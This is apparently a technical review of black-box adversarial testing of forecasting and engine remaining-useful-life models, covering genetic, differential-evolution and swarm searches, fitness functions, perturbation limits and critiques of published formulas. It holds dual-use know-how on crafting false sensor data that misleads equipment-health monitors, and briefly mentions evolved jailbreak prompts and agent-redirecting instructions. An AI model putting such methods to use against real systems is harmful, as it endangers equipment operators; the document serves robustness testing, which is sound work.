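# Black-box adversarial testing of time-series prediction models with evolutionary and swarm search

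## Forecasting models, health-monitoring models and black-box tests

Black-box adversarial testing looks for inputs on which a prediction model fails, without the tester needing to see how the model works inside. The tester alters a recorded input slightly, submits it to the model and reads the prediction, repeating this many times to find a small, believable alteration that makes the prediction badly wrong. The method was first developed mainly for image classifiers. Its use on time series, meaning readings that sensors record at successive moments, is more recent, and the literature on it is small.

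### From sensor readings to a prediction

A time-series model makes each prediction from an input window, which is a block of past readings. A window with T time steps and d sensors holds T × d numbers. The very small, invented window below has four time steps and three of the sensors on a jet engine. Each sensor's readings are scaled from 0, its lowest value in the data, to 1, its highest.

| Cycle | Temperature at compressor outlet | Pressure at compressor outlet | Fan speed |
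|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 98 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 99 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Working models use larger windows. The jet-engine models in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) take in 80 time steps from 14 sensors, or 1,120 numbers per prediction. The window slides forward one step with each new row of readings, dropping the oldest row.

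A forecasting model predicts future values of a series from the window, and its horizon is the number of steps it predicts. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, used the shortest possible horizon, one step. Their neural network takes a window of household electricity readings, one per minute, and predicts the next value. A model with a horizon of 24 steps would return 24 values from one window, so a tester would first have to decide whether an error in one value counts as a failure or whether to use the average error.

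Health-monitoring models estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly. They are part of prognostics and health management (PHM), the engineering practice of monitoring equipment and predicting its failure. The main quantity of interest is remaining useful life (RUL), the time a component will keep working before it crosses a failure threshold. An RUL model takes a window like the one above and returns a single number, such as 112 operating cycles.

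Early and late predictions have very different consequences. If the model predicts a failure too early, the operator pays for maintenance that a healthy engine did not need. If it predicts the failure too late, the operator may run the engine until it breaks. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) and *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) both describe the problem this way. Basak and colleagues looked only for overprediction because they judged it much more dangerous.

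### What counts as a failure when the output is a number

Failure is easy to recognise in a model that sorts inputs into classes. If a slight change to a photograph of a cat moves the output from "cat" to "truck", it has crossed a class boundary, and researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Regression, the prediction of a number, has no such boundary. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no natural margin, and Nguyen and Raff (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* that we must expect any change in the input to change the output somewhat.

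Zhou, Canady and colleagues posed the same problem both ways in *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, which makes the difference easy to see. They trained one network to output the RUL of a simulated jet engine and another to output its phase: "critical" up to 50 cycles of remaining life, "degrading" from 50 to 105, and "steady" above that. An altered window that moved the estimate from 100 cycles to 60 would cause a serious error but leave the phase at "degrading". A change from 107 to 103 would hardly matter, but it would change the phase from "steady" to "degrading".

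Their measurements differ in the same way. When Zhou and colleagues let each sensor reading move by up to 2% of its range, the mean error of the RUL network rose from 13.4 to 47.1 cycles. The accuracy of a two-class network that flagged engines within 15 cycles of failure fell from 94.6% to 55.9%. Unlike the error in cycles, accuracy doesn't show how far the predictions moved, only how many were wrong.

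So someone has to choose a tolerance. Hu and colleagues define an adversarial example for regression as the solution to a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≥ τ and x + δ ∈ X

Here f is the model and x is the seed, the recorded, unaltered window where the search starts. The perturbation δ is the change added to that window, ‖δ‖ is its size, and X is the set of admissible windows. The tolerance τ is the smallest movement in the prediction that matters for running the equipment. The original uses ε for the tolerance, but many other papers use ε for the largest permitted change to the input. An adversarial example here is a slightly changed, admissible window that moves the prediction by at least τ.

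*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) uses the same kind of threshold in its attack on networks that take an image and output a number. Mode and Hoque set no threshold. They required only that the predictions before and after the change differ, so almost any change to the input of a continuous function qualifies. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) instead fixes the largest permitted input change and looks for the greatest change in the output. A tolerance is still needed later to judge whether that output change is bad.

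A tolerance also needs a reference point. Hu and colleagues measured from the model's own prediction on the seed. Basak and colleagues measured from the true RUL and counted a success whenever the prediction exceeded it by more than 10%. By that rule, one of their networks failed on 28.4% of the unaltered test windows and 86.9% of the altered ones. Measuring from the true RUL makes sense for an operator, who cares whether the engine will break, but the effect of the perturbation is only the increase of about 58 percentage points. They deliberately used a percentage because a small overprediction near the end of an engine's life leaves little time to prepare. A 10% tolerance allows ten cycles of error when 100 remain, but only one when ten remain.

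### Access to the model, and who is testing

With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can compute its gradient, which shows how to change each reading to increase the error fastest. With black-box access, the tester can submit inputs and read predictions but cannot see weights or gradients. A query is one evaluation of the model on one window. SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, which summarises guidance from the US standards institute, also describes an intermediate level called gray-box access, where someone might know a model's architecture, for example, but not its parameters.

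A tester without access to the target model's gradients can train a substitute, or surrogate, model, compute perturbations on it with white-box methods, and apply them to the target in the hope that they transfer. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) names substitute models and evolutionary strategies as the usual routes for black-box attacks. A surrogate attack depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, whereas an evolutionary search queries the target directly and uses its outputs. Regression makes evolutionary search a little easier, because even the most limited black-box output is a number that moves up or down with the input, while a classifier may return only a label.

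Most of these papers describe an outside attacker. Mode and Hoque imagine someone who attaches a device to an aircraft's internal data network, records the sensor readings and injects altered ones. That person has to break in, work in real time and stay unnoticed, whereas a model's owner can test it offline on recorded windows with known outcomes, using as many queries as the computing budget allows.

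An outsider needs a perturbation that the monitoring system will not flag, while an owner wants one that could plausibly occur, through either an intruder or a faulty sensor. Hu and colleagues accordingly list operational errors and equipment malfunctions alongside deliberate attacks. An owner who holds the weights could use gradients, but black-box search is still useful when a supplier provides only an interface to the model, or when the software around the model includes steps with no usable gradient.

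### Early gradient attacks on engine models

The first attacks on RUL models were white-box. Mode and Hoque used two methods from image research. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to every reading in the window and moves each reading by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and limiting how far each reading can move from its original value.

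Mode and Hoque attacked three common types of neural network, using data on 37 engines from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulator of turbofan engines. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, describes the simulated histories. Each engine starts from a randomly chosen state of wear and deteriorates at an exponential rate. The table gives the root mean square error of the remaining useful life (RUL) predictions, in cycles.

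| Network | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (CNN) | 7.92 | 18.35 | 31.23 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 5.83 | 13.65 | 26.35 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 5.77 | 11.22 | 25.79 |

The first change in the top row, from 7.92 to 18.35, is an increase of about 132%, though the paper describes it as 231%. For one engine, BIM lowered the CNN's prediction from 132 cycles to 78. For another, the GRU's predictions under BIM stayed nearly flat for the first 129 cycles, so a wearing engine looked healthy. The attack could change each reading by 0.3 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, which is a lot for a perturbation that Mode and Hoque call stealthy.

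Basak and colleagues cut the limit to 0.01 and required a single perturbation, computed once, to work on any window, because an attacker may not have continuous access to the live readings. Even with both restrictions, the mean percentage error of their LSTM rose from 14.7% to 48.3%.

Perturbations in both studies transferred well. Mode and Hoque used BIM to compute perturbations on the CNN, and these raised the GRU's error to 24.12 cycles, close to the 25.79 from perturbations computed on the GRU itself. Transfer was much weaker in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), where five existing gradient methods, applied to one surrogate forecaster, raised the average squared error of three other forecasters by only 4% to 6% on one benchmark.

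The engine results are also less independent than they look. Mode and Hoque, Basak and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all used the same subset of the simulated data, and Basak and colleagues reused Mode and Hoque's trained networks. These results are good evidence that networks of this kind can be very sensitive to small changes, but weak evidence about monitors on real engines.

Work on forecasting still relies mainly on gradient methods, and *Fre-CW* (2025) notes that most of these were adapted from computer vision. The white-box attack of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues perturbs fewer than 10% of time steps and multiplies the prediction error by up to 2.42, but they compute that error only over the attacked steps.

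### The loop behind population-based search

A population-based metaheuristic is a general search procedure that improves a set of trial solutions over repeated rounds, using only a score for each. In adversarial testing a trial solution is a candidate, one perturbed input window under evaluation, and a set of candidates is a population. The score comes from a fitness function, usually the prediction error less a penalty for the size of the change. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, give a general form of the loop, which comes down to five steps:

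1. Initialise a population, for example by adding small random changes to the seed.
2. Score every candidate by querying the model and applying the fitness function.
3. Vary the candidates, altering or combining them to make new ones, and score these as well.
4. Select the candidates that go forward, favouring those with higher fitness.
5. Repeat from step 3 until some candidate passes the tolerance or the queries run out.

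Suppose a remaining-useful-life (RUL) model predicts 112 cycles for the seed, and 114, 109 and 121 for three candidates with changes of similar size. A tester looking for late predictions would favour the third candidate, make variants of it and query the model again. The tester does not need to know why that candidate raised the prediction. Genetic algorithms, differential evolution, particle swarm optimisation and artificial rabbits optimisation differ mainly in how they generate new candidates from earlier ones.

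### From image classifiers to the present

Two attacks on image classifiers set the pattern for these tests. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution to change a single pixel. Each candidate was five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, and the fitness function was a class probability returned by the classifier. With 400 candidates and at most 100 rounds, the search found a successful pixel for 68.36% of test images from a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. That version already contained blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images. On the original CIFAR-10, in a more restricted setting, the success rate ranged from 22.6% to 35.2%, depending on the network.

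*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm to change an image so that a classifier would assign it to a class the attacker chose. The search starts with copies of the original image with random noise added. Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents, and each child takes each pixel value from one of its two parents before random mutations are applied. The best candidate always survives to the next round. On CIFAR-10, GenAttack needed about 2,568 times fewer queries than ZOO, an earlier black-box attack that estimates the gradient by querying the model twice for each input value it examines. On ImageNet, where the images are much larger, it needed 237 times fewer.

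In their survey of evolutionary attacks on AI systems and defences against them, Dong and colleagues credit these two studies with establishing the basic formulation that many later attacks follow. Much of the newer work they cover evolves prompts that get around the safety training of language models, documents that corrupt the results of retrieval systems, and instructions that redirect software agents. The survey also covers attacks on predictive models for images, text, speech recognition, graphs and malware detection, but none on forecasting or RUL models. The nearest case is a genetic-algorithm attack on classifiers that identify people from records of their physical activity.

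Attack performance depends on how candidates are encoded, the fitness function, the quality of the model's feedback and the query budget. Many studies change several of these at once, so Dong and colleagues conclude in their survey that it is hard to isolate the contribution of evolutionary search itself. They call for more controlled comparisons with other black-box methods.

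## Setting up the test as a search problem

Before starting the search, the tester must decide which input values the search may change, how far it may change them, what counts as success and how many queries it may make. For an engine monitor, the tester might let the search change any reading in the window by up to 1% of that sensor's range, count a prediction at least 20 cycles away from the original as a success, and stop the search after 30,000 queries. Changing any of these choices can change whether the model passes the test.

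### Smallest change or largest error

There are two standard forms of the problem. The first is the one in Hu and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example: find the smallest ‖δ‖ for which |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≥ τ. In the second, the tester fixes the permitted change, ε, and looks for the largest error:

maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)| subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ X

The first form measures a safety margin, the smallest change in the readings that makes the prediction unacceptable. The second measures the worst outcome for a given amount of sensor error or tampering. The invented figures below show how far the predictions of two RUL models could move under each limit on the readings.

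| Largest permitted change (% of sensor range) | Model A (cycles) | Model B (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 26 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 30 | 75 |

With a tolerance of 20 cycles, Model A fails at a change of 0.5% or less and Model B fails only above 1%, so B looks safer under the first form. But if the sensors can be wrong by 2%, A looks much safer under the second. An engineer who knows how accurate the sensors are will usually want the second form. The first is more useful when people can't agree on a limit.

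The largest possible movement cannot shrink as the limit rises, so the answer to the table's first form is the lowest limit at which that movement reaches τ. A tester can find it by solving the second form repeatedly with higher or lower limits, but each run requires another full search. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that the exact smallest change is hard to find in a deep network, so researchers often fix a bound instead, which is a practical reason to prefer the second form. In both forms, an imperfect search makes the model look more robust than it is, because it overestimates the smallest change in the first and underestimates the largest error in the second.

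Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, use the second form. They use particle swarm optimisation to search for the false weather data that moves a wind forecast furthest from its original value. They call their setting white-box, although the swarm needs only the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues' search with artificial rabbits optimisation is also closer to the second form than to their own definition, because it maximises prediction error within a limit on each reading, with a penalty for larger changes.

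### Where to measure the error from

Both forms measure from the clean prediction, f(x), the model's output on the unaltered seed. Basak and colleagues measured from the true value, y, instead. The two measures are linked by a simple sum:

f(x + δ) − y = [f(x + δ) − f(x)] + [f(x) − y]

The first bracket is the effect of the perturbation, and the second is the model's error on the unperturbed seed. Suppose an engine has 100 cycles left, the model predicts 112 for the seed, and a perturbation raises this to 121. The prediction is now 21 cycles from the true value, but the perturbation caused only 9 of them. With a tolerance of 20, the model fails on this candidate if the test measures error from the true value, but not if it measures change from the seed prediction. If the engine had 130 cycles left instead, the same perturbation would have improved the prediction.

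*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) also measures from the true value, and looks for the smallest input change that puts the output at least t above the true value. A seed that the model already overpredicts by t or more meets that condition without any change. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* avoids this by setting two thresholds, the second at least as high as the first. The error on the original window must be at or below the first threshold, and the error on the altered window must be above the second.

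The clean prediction has the opposite weakness. A useless model that predicts 100 cycles for every engine passes every test of this kind because its prediction never changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested large forecasting models that work on new series without further training. They used the clean prediction to build their attacks and warn that this makes robustness scores hard to compare between models with different ordinary errors. To correct for this, they divide the increase in error by the original error. They acknowledge that this has a drawback too. An increase of 0.18 scores 9 if the original error was 0.02, but 0.36 if it was 0.50.

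An outside attacker has little choice but to measure from the clean prediction instead of the true value, because the future values are not available when the attack takes place. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give this reason for the substitution in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, and *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* justifies it by assuming that the model is roughly right to begin with. An owner testing on recorded windows has the true values and can report both measures. Hu and colleagues use the clean prediction in their definition but the true value in their search. This probably matters little for their model, whose ordinary error was small.

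A third option is to choose a target and minimise the forecast's distance from it. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* uses a target of zero in its white-box attacks, and Liu and colleagues use random noise with the same mean and spread as the input. Zhang and colleagues build targets from the model's own forecast by scaling it, flipping it, adding a steady drift or shifting it a few steps. They found that allowing larger changes stopped helping beyond some point and could overshoot the target. For an RUL model, where late predictions are the dangerous ones, the tester can use a simpler, one-sided goal by dropping the absolute value and maximising f(x + δ) − f(x).

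### How many numbers the search must choose

If every reading can change, the search has one variable for each reading. A window of 96 time steps from nine sensors gives 96 × 9 = 864 variables, compared with only five in the one-pixel attack on image classifiers. Ninety-six steps is a common input length in forecasting research, and nine is the number of fuel-cell variables for which Hu and colleagues list limits. Even if each reading could only rise by a fixed amount, fall by the same amount or stay the same, there would be 3⁸⁶⁴, or about 10⁴¹², possible perturbations.

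Changing only a few time steps makes the problem smaller. Altering ten steps across all nine sensors leaves 90 values to choose, but the search must also select which ten steps to alter, and there are about 11 trillion possible combinations. Zhang and colleagues avoid that choice by perturbing the last steps in the window by default. When they computed gradients for their forecasting models, the models were usually most sensitive to the steps nearest the forecast. However, one of them, Moirai, was also consistently sensitive at particular positions, possibly because it processes its input in blocks. Perturbing only the last steps could therefore miss failures elsewhere in the window.

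The tester can also restrict which series may change. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) forbids any change to the series whose forecast is under attack and allows changes to only a few of the others. For a fuel cell, the tester would search for faulty temperature readings that could spoil a voltage forecast while the voltage readings stayed correct.

Limiting the total size of the changes can have a similar effect without specifying any steps or sensors. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) notes that such a limit tends to produce perturbations with only a few non-zero entries. If the total is fixed and the model responds roughly in proportion to each change, changing only the most sensitive reading has the largest effect. A population search doesn't inherently favor changing only a few readings, since random variation normally alters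 many at once.

The other main approach is to build the perturbation from smooth curves. For each sensor s, the change at time step t can be a weighted sum of K cosine waves:

δ(t, s) = c(1, s) · cos(πt/T) + c(2, s) · cos(2πt/T) + … + c(K, s) · cos(Kπt/T)

The search then chooses the weights c instead of the readings. Eight waves for each of nine sensors give 72 variables, a twelfth of the original number. This reduction comes from leaving out the faster waves, because a complete set would need as many weights as readings. A search limited to slow waves can find failures caused by a drifting sensor but will miss those that depend on a single spike. *Fre-CW* describes another way to make perturbations smooth, in which Pialla and colleagues let every reading vary and penalise roughness.

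Zhang and colleagues compared point-by-point changes, cosine waves and wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the window. Wavelets degraded the predictions most. Their search tried one direction at a time and kept those that raised the error, so the result is only indirect evidence about which representation would suit a population-based search.

### Limits on the change

The size of a perturbation depends on how the tester combines the individual changes. The most common limit in this work caps the change to any one reading. With a cap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, all 864 readings may move by 0.01 at once. A limit on Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, would have to be about 0.29 to permit the same perturbation. It would also permit a change of 0.29 in a single reading, which an operator would be far more likely to notice. Zhang and colleagues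 argue that time series need limits on both the number of altered steps and the size of each change.

An absolute limit allows the same maximum change at every reading. Hu and colleagues keep each scaled reading within a fixed distance of the seed, then within the sensor's allowed range, which matters for readings already near the edge of that range. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 2% of the mean of the whole dataset, so the limit is also constant within any one series.

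A proportional limit scales with the reading. Yang and colleagues allow changes of 1%, 5% or 10%, so at 5% a wind speed of 10 metres per second can change by up to 0.5, and a speed of 1 by up to 0.05. Their printed formula applies these limits to the injected change instead of the altered reading, which would nearly double every value, but their explanation and results fit a limit on the altered reading.

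Proportional limits suit quantities with a natural zero, such as wind speed. For temperature, they depend on the units. A 5% limit allows a change of 1 degree at 20 °C, but the same temperature is about 293 kelvin, and 5% of that is nearly 15 degrees. If the data has been rescaled to have an average of zero, a reading equal to the average could not change at all.

Zhang and colleagues scale their limit by the variance of the window, which raises a similar problem. Variance is in squared units, so converting a series from kilowatts to watts multiplies the readings by 1,000 and the permitted change by a million. Scaling by the standard deviation would avoid this. Their main results also average over limits from 0.25 to 1 times the variance. For a series with a variance of 1, the largest limit allows each altered reading to move by a full standard deviation, which is hard to call small.

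For equipment, limits set separately for each sensor are easiest to justify, because an engineer can base them on the instrument's stated accuracy or the size of past faults. A single percentage for every sensor may be too loose for a precise thermometer and too strict for a noisy flow meter.

### The query budget

A population search uses roughly one query per candidate per round. In a timing comparison, Hu and colleagues used 300 candidates and 100 rounds, or about 30,000 queries per seed. Each seed would take 30 seconds with a model that runs on the tester's own computer and answers in a millisecond. With a supplier's interface that accepts one query per second, each seed would take more than eight hours, and a hundred seeds would take over a month.

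The query budget also affects what a comparison between methods can show. Zhang and colleagues limited ZOO, which estimates a gradient from queries, to 500 queries. At two queries per variable, one complete estimate for the 864-variable window would take 1,728. A fair comparison must give each method the same number of queries, and a useful report states that number. Yang and colleagues do not report their swarm size or number of rounds, so readers cannot work out how many queries their attack used.

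### When one reading appears in many windows

So far the search has treated each window separately, but a deployed model makes a prediction at every step, and successive windows overlap. With windows of 96 steps, one reading can appear in 96 of them. Suppose the best perturbation for the window ending at cycle 100 raises that cycle's fan speed from 0.46 to 0.47, and the best one for the next window lowers the same reading to 0.45. The sensor recorded only one value for cycle 100, so the two perturbations cannot both occur in the same history.

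This does not matter to a tester who wants one bad prediction, because one window is enough. It matters when researchers perturb every window separately and report the average error, because no single set of faulty readings could have produced that average. An intruder who can rewrite stored data between predictions could avoid the problem, and Yang and colleagues consider attacks on stored data. However, *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, published in February 2026, argues that repeatedly altering the same reading would be easy to detect.

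Its solution is to attach the perturbation to the time of the reading instead of to the window. Each time t has one perturbation, pₜ, and every window containing t must use it. The attack then looks for the pₜ that does the most damage across all of those windows:

maximise the sum of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) over every window i that contains time t, subject to |pₜ,ₛ| ≤ ε · |vₜ,ₛ| for each sensor s

Here L is the squared prediction error, yᵢ holds the true future values, vₜ,ₛ is the original reading, and δᵢ consists of the shared perturbations for the times in window i. In the experiments ε was 0.1, so each reading could change by up to 10%.

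The method uses gradients instead of a population. In each of ten rounds, it computes the gradient for every window, sums the gradients that belong to the same time step, and moves the shared perturbation in the direction that raises the total error, with some momentum from earlier rounds. This requires white-box access, so the black-box results come only from transfer between forecasters. The table shows the average increase in squared error alongside the best result from eight existing methods.

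| Dataset | White-box, new method | White-box, best existing | Transfer, new method | Transfer, best existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The existing methods were handicapped because they produced contradictory values for each time, and the researchers made them consistent by picking one at random, which breaks up any pattern that relied on several readings changing together. Bayesian optimisation, a search method that does not need gradients, did especially badly, with an average white-box effect that ranged from a 0.9% increase to a 1.0% decrease. Its perturbations also gave almost identical errors whether it had searched the target model or a different one, so they seem to have contained little information specific to either model.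 These results are weak evidence of how well a query-based search would do if it kept the shared readings consistent from the start.

Such a search would take many queries. For a record of 1,000 time steps from nine sensors, the shared perturbation has 9,000 variables. The record contains 905 windows of 96 steps, so scoring one complete candidate takes 905 queries, and scoring 30,000 candidates would take about 27 million. A tester could reduce this number by changing only a few time steps in each new candidate and re-scoring only the windows that contain them.

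### Testing on data as it arrives

Both approaches above assume that the tester has the whole record. In INTARG, published in April 2026, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues consider an attacker who sees readings as they arrive and can keep only the recent ones. They train the forecaster on 75% of an initial buffer and use the other 25% to calibrate a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next value with a set probability. The attack goes ahead only when the current interval's width is in roughly the top 10% of recent widths.

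INTARG is also white-box and gradient-based. Once its timing rule selects a moment, INTARG applies FGSM, BIM or a version of FGSM with momentum. It does not use population search, but a black-box tester could use the same timing rule if the model output intervals.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say they attack when the model is most confident, and they treat a wide prediction interval as a sign of confidence. But they also say that prediction intervals widen when the data are volatile and narrow when the data are stable. Their rule therefore picks the moments when the model is least certain and already likely to make large errors without an attack.

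Their main result, a factor of 2.42, compares the selective attack with one that ignores uncertainty, not with unaltered data. They measure error from the true values but don't report the model's ordinary error at the attacked steps, so some of the advantage may come from choosing steps that were already hard to predict.

Live testing makes the search smaller. If the tester leaves earlier perturbations in place, as the February 2026 work requires, only the newest row can change, so a nine-sensor model has nine variables to search at each step instead of 864. If readings arrive once a minute, a search with 20 candidates and ten rounds would need to make 200 queries within that minute. The true future value is not yet known, so the search has to measure how far the prediction moves from the clean one. It also has to choose each value before later readings arrive. A value chosen to spoil the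 current prediction stays in the next 95 windows, where it may do less damage or even reduce the error.

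## Fitness functions that rank candidate perturbations

A population search gets all its information about the model through the fitness function, so the choice of function largely determines which failures the search finds. The fitness function is usually an error term minus a weighted penalty for the size of the change. The tester also needs a rule for candidates that contain impossible readings.

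### Error, similarity and weight

HERO, the fuel-cell testing method of Hu and colleagues, measures error with a prediction loss, the sum of squared differences between the model's forecast and the true values. Squaring gives extra importance to large errors. A forecast that is wrong by 4 at one step has a loss of 16, while one that is wrong by 1 at each of four steps has a loss of 4. The similarity loss is the average squared change to the readings. Despite its name, it is high when the altered window differs a lot from the seed. HERO combines the two losses like this:

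fitness = α · N(prediction loss) − (1 − α) · N(similarity loss)

N stands for min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value in a set and divides by the range, so the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues use a simpler function in their wind study:

fitness = |f(x + δ) − f(x)| − α · ‖δ‖₁

The L1 size, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. Nothing is scaled, so α directly sets how far the forecast must move to justify each unit of input change. With their value of 0.1, altering the past wind speeds by a total of 1 metre per second improves the fitness only if it moves the forecast by more than 0.1 metres per second. Suppose the input is four readings of 5 metres per second and each can change by 5%. The total change is then at most 1, and the penalty at most 0.1. Their attacks moved forecasts by more than 1 metre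 per second on average, so a penalty that small would only decide between candidates that moved the forecast by nearly the same amount.

Compared with an L1 penalty, a squared penalty also favours small changes spread across the window. Raising ten readings by 0.1 has the same L1 size as raising one reading by 1, but its sum of squares is 0.1 instead of 1.

Neither penalty accounts for shape. Both give the same score to raising every reading by 0.01, which looks like a badly calibrated sensor, and to alternately raising and lowering readings by 0.01, which looks like jitter. A roughness penalty like the one Pialla and colleagues use would penalise the jitter more. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, argue more generally that the smallest change to a time series is not always the least noticeable. Their measure, used in attacks on classifiers, compares an altered series' distance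 from the centre of its original class with its distance from the centre of the wrong class. An RUL model has no classes, so the measure doesn't carry over directly.

### Scores that depend on the other candidates

HERO scales its losses because their raw sizes can be very different. The table shows the fitness of four invented candidates at three values of α.

| Candidate | Prediction loss | Similarity loss | Scaled prediction loss | Scaled similarity loss | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
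|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.013 | 0.104 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.889 | 0.625 | −0.171 | 0.132 | 0.586 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.009 | 1 | 1 | −0.400 | 0 | 0.600 |

Without scaling, Candidate 4 would rank first at any α above about 0.03, because the similarity losses are so small. With scaling, Candidate 2 ranks first at α = 0.3, Candidate 3 at 0.5 and Candidate 4 at 0.8. The ranking therefore depends on α, but Hu and colleagues do not report the value they used.

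If Candidate 4 is removed and α stays at 0.5, the largest prediction loss is 0.90 and the largest similarity loss is 0.006. Candidate 3 has both, so its scaled values are both 1 and its fitness falls to 0. Candidate 2 now ranks first with a fitness of 0.088. Removing Candidate 4 has reversed the order of Candidates 2 and 3, even though neither candidate has changed and the model would give the same predictions for both.

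Hu and colleagues do not specify which values they use to find the minimum and maximum for min-max scaling. If they use the current population, which is the natural reading, scores from different rounds are not comparable. An unchanged candidate could score 0.6 in round 10 and 0.2 in round 11. They argue that the search eventually converges by assuming that the best score never gets worse between rounds, but a scale that changes between rounds can't guarantee this. Scaling also exaggerates trivial differences late in a search. If the prediction losses in a population range only from 0.900 to 0.901, min-max scaling stretches them from 0 to 1.

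A fixed scale avoids these problems. If each reading can change by at most 0.1, the average squared change cannot exceed 0.01, so the tester can divide every similarity loss by 0.01 and every prediction loss by a fixed reference value, here 1.00. At α = 0.5, the four candidates then score 0, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, and Candidate 3 ranks first whether or not Candidate 4 is present.

### Formulas that contradict each other

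The HERO paper gives two conflicting versions of its objective. Equation 9, which first sets out the optimisation problem, maximises the prediction loss plus α times the distance from the seed, but the fitness function in equation 14 subtracts the distance. With the plus sign, larger changes score higher, so Candidate 4 would win at every positive α. Raising α also makes distance more important in equation 9 but less important in equation 14.

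The plus sign in equation 9 is probably a mistake. Hu and colleagues explain that the distance term keeps the altered windows realistic, and that they select candidates with a high prediction loss and a low similarity loss. To do this, the fitness function must subtract the distance term. A search programmed from equation 9 as written will push readings towards their limits.

The wind study has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues' objective (equation 8) subtracts a penalty for total input change, but their printed rules for updating the best candidates (equations 13 and 14) compare only how far the forecast moved. Suppose one candidate moves the forecast by 2.00 metres per second with a total input change of 0.2, and another moves it by 2.01 with a total change of 1.0. The first ranks higher under equation 8, with a score of 1.98 against 1.91, but the update rules select the second.

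Yang and colleagues found that the average input change was a little over 4% when the limit was 5%, and they credit the penalty for keeping it below the limit. But a swarm that starts from the seed and runs for a limited number of rounds could also stay below the limit without a penalty, so we can't tell from this result which version they ran.

### Impossible inputs

Random variation can create readings that the equipment could never produce, such as a negative flow rate. Both studies use the simplest remedy, clipping, which moves an out-of-range reading to the nearest permitted value. The tester can instead reject the whole candidate, which avoids a query but works badly with large windows. If each of 864 readings has a 1% chance of going out of range, only about one candidate in 5,900 has every reading in range. Clipping would keep every candidate and adjust about nine readings in each.

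Clipping treats each reading separately, so it can't enforce relationships between readings. For example, a fuel cell's current density is its current divided by its active area. If a search changes current and current density independently, the window can be physically impossible even though both values are within their normal ranges.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) turn such rules into penalties in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. The rule a ≤ b has a penalty of max(0, a − b), and a = b has a penalty of |a − b|. When two rules must both hold, their penalties are added, and when either one is enough, the smaller penalty is used. The total is zero only if the candidate satisfies the combined rules. Unlike rejection, this distinguishes small violations from large ones. The tester should put the penalties on a common scale before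 combining them, or a rule about pressure in millibars may outweigh one about temperature in degrees.

Random changes almost never satisfy exact equalities, so it is often easier to let the search change the current and then calculate the current density from it.

The search needs to account for the rules for valid inputs from the start. Simonetto and colleagues tested a standard gradient attack on a neural network that detects malicious network traffic. The attack fooled the network on every example, but none of the altered examples obeyed the rules. After repair with a mathematical solver, they all obeyed the rules but no longer fooled the network. The team's evolutionary search, MoEvA2, included penalties for breaking the rules in its fitness function and succeeded on all 389 examples.

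### When late predictions cost more

Squared error treats early and late predictions alike. Suppose an engine has 100 cycles left. One candidate perturbation makes the model predict 75, for a squared error of 625, and another makes it predict 120, for a squared error of 400. A search based on squared error would rank the first candidate higher, although the late prediction of 120 is more dangerous.

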